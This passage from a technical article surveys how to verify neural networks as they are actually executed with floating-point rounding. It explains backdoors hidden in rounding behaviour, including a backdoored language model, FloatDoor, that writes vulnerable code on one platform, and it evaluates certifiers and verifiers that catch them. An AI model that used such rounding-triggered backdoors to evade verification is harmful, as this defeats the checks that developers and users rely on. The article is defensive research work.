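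They did not test the backdoors against a robustness verifier either. They discuss a method for verifying compilers but conclude that it does not apply directly, because it looks for logical mistakes and these rounding differences are not mistakes. An exact re-check of the original network would not analyse the compiled program or its rounding. It might still find a nearby counterexample in real arithmetic, but nobody appears to have checked. The patch may also lie outside the certified radius, in which case a "robust" verdict would not rule it out.

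*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. Given identical inputs, its backdoored model is three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as on other platforms.

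## Verifying the network as it is executed

An exact re-check misses three of the five machine-triggered backdoors because its verdict is about the real-arithmetic network. A verifier that is to exclude them needs a different target. Let r(x′; θ, E) again be the set of outputs that the computing environment E can produce from the weights θ and the altered image x′. The deployed network is robust at x if

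every output in r(x′; θ, E) has the label λ, for every admissible x′.

Jia and Rinard would accept either an accurate or a conservative model of rounding. An accurate model reproduces every rounding step of one program. A conservative model computes a range that contains every result rounding could produce, which requires less information about the program but leaves more inputs uncertified.

### What interval bounds cover

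Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the deployed network's rounding errors as well as the verifier's own, if the network adds terms in one known order and the verifier computes its bounds in the same order and number format. The proof relies on the fact that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Therefore, if the network's partial sum lies between the verifier's bounds and the network and verifier add the same term, the network's rounded sum lies between the new bounds.

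This guarantee fails if the order is unknown or varies. For example, in binary64 with ω = 2^53, a network that computes (1 + 1) + ω gets exactly ω + 2, but one that computes (ω + 1) + 1 gets ω, because rounding removes the 1 both times.

| Order | Network's result | Interval computed in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + ω | ω + 2 | from ω + 2 to ω + 2 |
| (ω + 1) + 1 | ω | from ω to ω + 4 |

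Both intervals contain the exact sum, so both are correct for real arithmetic. But a verifier that follows the first order always computes the sum as ω + 2, so it misses the result ω that a network returns when it adds in the second order. If the network then subtracts ω, it gets 2 in the first order and 0 in the second, and Order2 uses this difference.

Trying every order is infeasible, since even ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

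A verifier can do without the worst order if it has a limit that no order exceeds. According to a classical result, a computer that adds n numbers in any order gets a sum that differs from the exact one by at most about

(n − 1) · u · (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^-53 in binary64 and 2^-24 in binary32. In Order3, which every tested verifier missed, a neuron adds 514 terms whose absolute values total about 2^54, so the limit is about 1,026. The exact sum is 512. A verifier that used this limit would have to consider a sum of 0, and with it the shifted labels. This follows from the formula, and no published test appears to have tried it. The limit takes almost no time to calculate, but actual rounding errors are usually far smaller, so a verifier that allows for it may reject inputs that are robust.

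### A lead that rounding cannot overturn

Murray uses the same kind of limit in a new certifier that extends the Lipschitz test, which requires the top class's score to exceed every other class's score by more than L·ε. The constant L is valid only in real arithmetic. In the deployed network, rounding can change a score by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close images, so no such constant exists for that network.

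The certifier therefore keeps the real-arithmetic constant and subtracts two allowances for rounding. It certifies x if, for every rival class j,

m̂_j(x) − L_j·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

Here m̂_j(x) is the lead over class j when the deployed network runs on x. E_x is the most that rounding can change this lead, and E_ball is the most that rounding can change the lead at any image within Euclidean distance ε of x.

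The proof bounds how much the lead can shrink in three steps. Switching from the deployed network to the real-arithmetic one at x reduces the lead by at most E_x. Moving from x to another image x′ in real arithmetic reduces it by at most L_j·ε. Switching back to the deployed network at x′ reduces it by at most E_ball. If the lead is larger than the sum of these three bounds, the deployed network gives x′ the same label as x.

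The certifier calculates the allowances layer by layer. Let Δ_k be a limit on the distance between the outputs of layer k in the two networks. The input is the same for both, so Δ_0 is 0, and after that

Δ_k = α_k·Δ_(k−1) + β_k.

The factor α_k carries earlier errors forward. It is approximately the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The term β_k is the layer's own rounding error, roughly

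β_k ≈ (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖.

In this formula, n is the number of inputs to the layer, ‖|W|‖ is the spectral norm of the absolute weights, ‖b‖ is the length of the bias vector, and r is an upper limit on the length of the layer's input vector for any image in the ball. The certifier also checks that no result can overflow, because the error formulas fail if one does.

The large biases in Murray's altered networks make r large. In the MNIST version, a bias of one million in each of 128 neurons makes r at least 11 million at the output layer, so (n + 1)·u·r is about 87. The certifier multiplies this by the size of the output weights and makes this allowance twice, once for x and once for the ball. It certified no image on any of the three altered networks, so it rejected all 598 certificates Murray had refuted. It also rejected every counterexample he had found at tiny radii in the unaltered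 networks.

The switch and the detectors should also fail the test, although he didn't try it on either. The certifier computes L from the spectral norms of the layers, so L is enormous if the network contains a weight of 2^24 or more, or a chain of smaller weights with the same product. Before testing the digit classifier, the inspector would have to rewrite its convolutional layers as fully connected ones. An image chosen for a GPU-specific backdoor would fail because its top two class scores are almost equal.

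### Assumptions, and what a machine has checked

The certifier needs the number format but not the order in which a neuron adds its weighted inputs. However, the theory assumes that the bias is added last. Software that started the sum with a large bias could make larger errors than the formula for β_k allows, so it would need a bigger allowance.

The other assumptions concern the network and the machine. The layers must be fully connected, and the activation function must not round, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid. Every operation must round separately to the nearest representable number, as the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic prescribes. The machine must also not replace numbers very close to zero with zero. TensorFlow does this in binary32, and Murray derives slightly larger allowances for such software. He leaves merged operations and hardware-specific routines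 to future work, so a certificate for the original network would not rule out a backdoor that appears after compilation.

Rocq, a theorem prover, checked the main theory, including the certification test, the overflow conditions and the method for calculating spectral norms. The proof assumes a few standard facts about spectral norms. It covers only sequential addition, so the claim about other orders relies on the textbook result. Rocq also did not check the allowances for software that replaces tiny numbers with zero.

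The program that produced the measurements, about 2,000 lines of Python, has not been proved correct. Murray wrote it with the help of generative AI and audited it. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduced the results of an earlier, formally verified certifier on three networks. This is good evidence that the real-arithmetic part is correct, but an error in the new code for rounding could still lead to a false certificate.

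### The cost in certified inputs

The additional allowances reduce the number of inputs certified. Murray measured this reduction on six networks running in binary32. Three classify the image sets he had used before, two recognise handwritten letters and digits from the EMNIST collection, and one classifies the HIGGS particle-physics data. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

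| Network | Real arithmetic | Deployed, worst-case allowances | Deployed, measured allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses measurements made before deployment. The worst-case allowances assume that every layer's outputs are as large as the weights permit, which is rarely true. The certifier can instead run the network on x in binary64 and measure how large the outputs are and how far the binary32 results differ from them. It then adds the binary64 run's own small error limit, which keeps the test sound.

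CIFAR-10 loses the most because it combines long input vectors, which increase rounding errors, with a small radius. On average, its rounding allowance is 1.09 times L·ε, so the required lead more than doubles. The EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers, but its average allowance is 0.08 times L·ε and it loses only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

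Width has a smaller effect. On HIGGS, the loss with worst-case allowances rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons. The widest version has five hidden layers and, judging by the layer sizes, about 4.2 million weights, which makes it the largest network in these tests. The allowances eliminated no certificates in binary64, but the certifier issued none in binary16, a half-precision format with 11 significant bits.

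All six networks came from a training method that keeps L small. An ordinary network would probably receive far fewer certificates, even in real arithmetic, so a builder who wants certificates has to train the network to keep L small.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics cards. GPUPoly can analyse a binary32 network in binary32, but its own rounding then widens the bounds so much that it proves almost nothing on four of five networks.

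He therefore also tested a modified version that calculates in binary64 and allows for the network's binary32 rounding in multiplication but not in addition. This version underestimates the rounding, so it certifies more images than a sound one would. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. The figures for Murray's certifier use measured allowances.

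| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, binary32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

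GPUPoly loses more because it makes an allowance at every multiplication, and these allowances compound through the depth and width of the network. Murray's certifier was also at least ten times faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

Each method had an advantage in this comparison. GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel, and the box it checked lay inside Murray's ball, which made its task easier. But the networks were trained for a Lipschitz test, which favours his certifier.

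GPUPoly's developers say that it covers any order of addition, and Murray accepts this without testing it. The example with 1, 1 and ω is a reason to doubt the claim. GPUPoly widens each product by one step of the number format and rounds its sums outward. If it adds the small terms before ω, these margins allow for an error of only a few units at 2^53, but Order3, which DeepPoly missed, can lose 512.

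### Verifying the program code

The most direct way to verify the deployed network is to verify its program. C code specifies the number format and the order of every addition, which the usual exchange format for networks leaves unspecified. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse this code, including its floating-point rounding. They try to prove that no permitted input makes the program reach an error state.

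Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example of what verifying the executed program can reveal. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises in real arithmetic. In binary32, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would certify that the function never falls, which is false for the program.

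Eight software verifiers were tested on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, of which 450 are known to be safe and 462 are known to contain a violation. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The table shows the six verifiers that solved the most programs.

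| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | Timed out | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | counted as errors | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 539 | 211 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 243 | 472 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 482 | 371 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 292 | 583 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 754 | 110 |

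CBMC solved the most programs, but nearly a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. All of these errors were false alarms, which a user can refute by running the program. PeSCo gave ten wrong "safe" verdicts, which are equivalent to false certificates, all on whole networks that encode logic puzzles.

The first column matters most for certification, because only a correct "safe" verdict can support a certificate. ESBMC has the best result there, with 76 of 450, and gave no wrong answers. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, though they say they ran it unchanged, as an outside user would. The results also vary between versions. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

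Many of the wrong answers involve mathematical functions such as the exponential. The C language doesn't specify exactly how these functions round, so the result depends on the library. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library to the programs, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the programs that call these functions disappeared. Adding the library code doesn't help with ReLU networks, which don't need these functions.

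Network size is a much greater obstacle. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 programs in one group of small networks, and ten of those 16 had layers of only four neurons. CBMC solved 80 of 296 problems about control networks with two layers of 64 to 256 neurons each, and no other tool solved any of them. The backdoored digit classifier has thousands of ReLUs, so it is probably far too large for these tools to verify.

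If a tool could handle a network of that size, it would find the 2021 switch, the precision detectors and the order detectors whenever the code activates them, because it would follow the same steps as the program. The certificate would apply only to that code. The compiler would have to keep the written order of operations, and the product could not use a parallel library instead. Any change to the arithmetic would require a new verification.

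### Adding rounding to the MILP

MIPVerify constrains each neuron's input to equal the exact sum of its terms. A verifier can relax this constraint to let the computed sum differ from the exact one by up to the any-order limit. With ω = 2^54, neuron C sums three terms whose absolute values total about 2^55, so the limit is 8. When the trigger is present, the solver would have to consider every input to C from −7 to 9.

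The relaxed constraints should also catch the disguised switch that an exact re-check misses. In the two-layer example with ω = 2^60, C's exact input is −8, but the constraints allow a rounding error of up to 512 in its sum alone. Rounding could therefore make C active, so the verifier could no longer treat it as always inactive.

The solver's own arithmetic would still be a problem, because at 2^54 a floating-point solver makes errors almost as large as the allowance. A reliable method would therefore need both the relaxed constraints and an exact solver or proof checker.

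*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024) presents FMIPVerify, a verifier of this general kind. According to Murray, it combines MILP with intervals of real numbers and covers the network's floating-point execution. It was tested on networks about a tenth the size of Murray's, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on the backdoored networks.

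Constraint programming is an alternative to MILP. The solver keeps a range for every variable and repeatedly uses the constraints to narrow the ranges, splitting them when it can narrow them no further. If a range becomes empty, that part of the problem contains no counterexample. Tsao and Talbot propose this approach in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* because verifiers that are sound in theory can lose that soundness in floating-point implementations. Rounding the ranges outward protects the verifier's own calculation, but the constraints would need the same allowance for rounding as the MILP to cover the deployed network as well.

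### Networks that calculate with integers

A builder could also make the network easier to verify by avoiding floating-point arithmetic. Many small processors support only integers, so developers quantize the network, which means converting its weights and intermediate values to whole numbers with a fixed scale (a fixed-point format).

Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Within that range, ω + 1 − ω is always 1, so neither the switch nor the order detectors can work by rounding away the 1. Overflow is easy to rule out with common formats. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products.

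Results can still differ in two ways. Some processors replace a sum that is too large with the largest available number, so the order of addition matters again. With a maximum of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. The network also scales its totals back to 8 bits after each layer, and one library may round where another drops the last digits. A builder could try to turn either difference into a detector. The verifier therefore has to be given the word lengths, the scaling rule and the overflow behavior.

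In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas model quantized networks bit by bit, so the constraints describe the same calculation the processor performs. Their method solved more problems than earlier SMT methods on most benchmarks and, where both succeeded, took about a tenth of the time.

Smaller numbers should help the solver too, since binary64 represents every 32-bit integer exactly. But the solver also divides and applies tolerances, so an exact check of its result is still worthwhile. The certificate applies only to the quantized network, so it doesn't cover rounding in a floating-point version the builder might ship.

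### Fixing the software

A network that needs floating-point numbers can still run on deterministic software, which always adds in the same order and so produces only one possible output for each image. Interval bounds that follow this order then hold for the deployed network, and attack searches and test runs evaluate the same function that customers will use.

A change of batch size can activate Order1 even on a machine that gives the same result when a run is repeated. The order of addition must therefore also be independent of the batch size, the load and the other images in the batch. The easiest way to ensure this is to add one term at a time on a single processor core, as Murray did when running his networks, but this is slower than using parallel hardware.

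Deterministic software runs operations in a fixed order, which a verifier can know and follow. This does not remove a backdoor, because a builder who knows the order can still design a detector for it and add an input trigger.

An inspector would also have to confirm that the product uses the approved arithmetic. The detectors built by Szász and colleagues could test this, because their sums change with the number format or the order of addition. The inspector could run several such sums on the target machine, at different batch sizes, and compare the results bit for bit with those of the verified program. A mismatch would prove that the arithmetic differs. Matching results would be weaker evidence, because software can add in a different order for layers of a different size. The test sums should therefore have the same dimensions as the network's layers.
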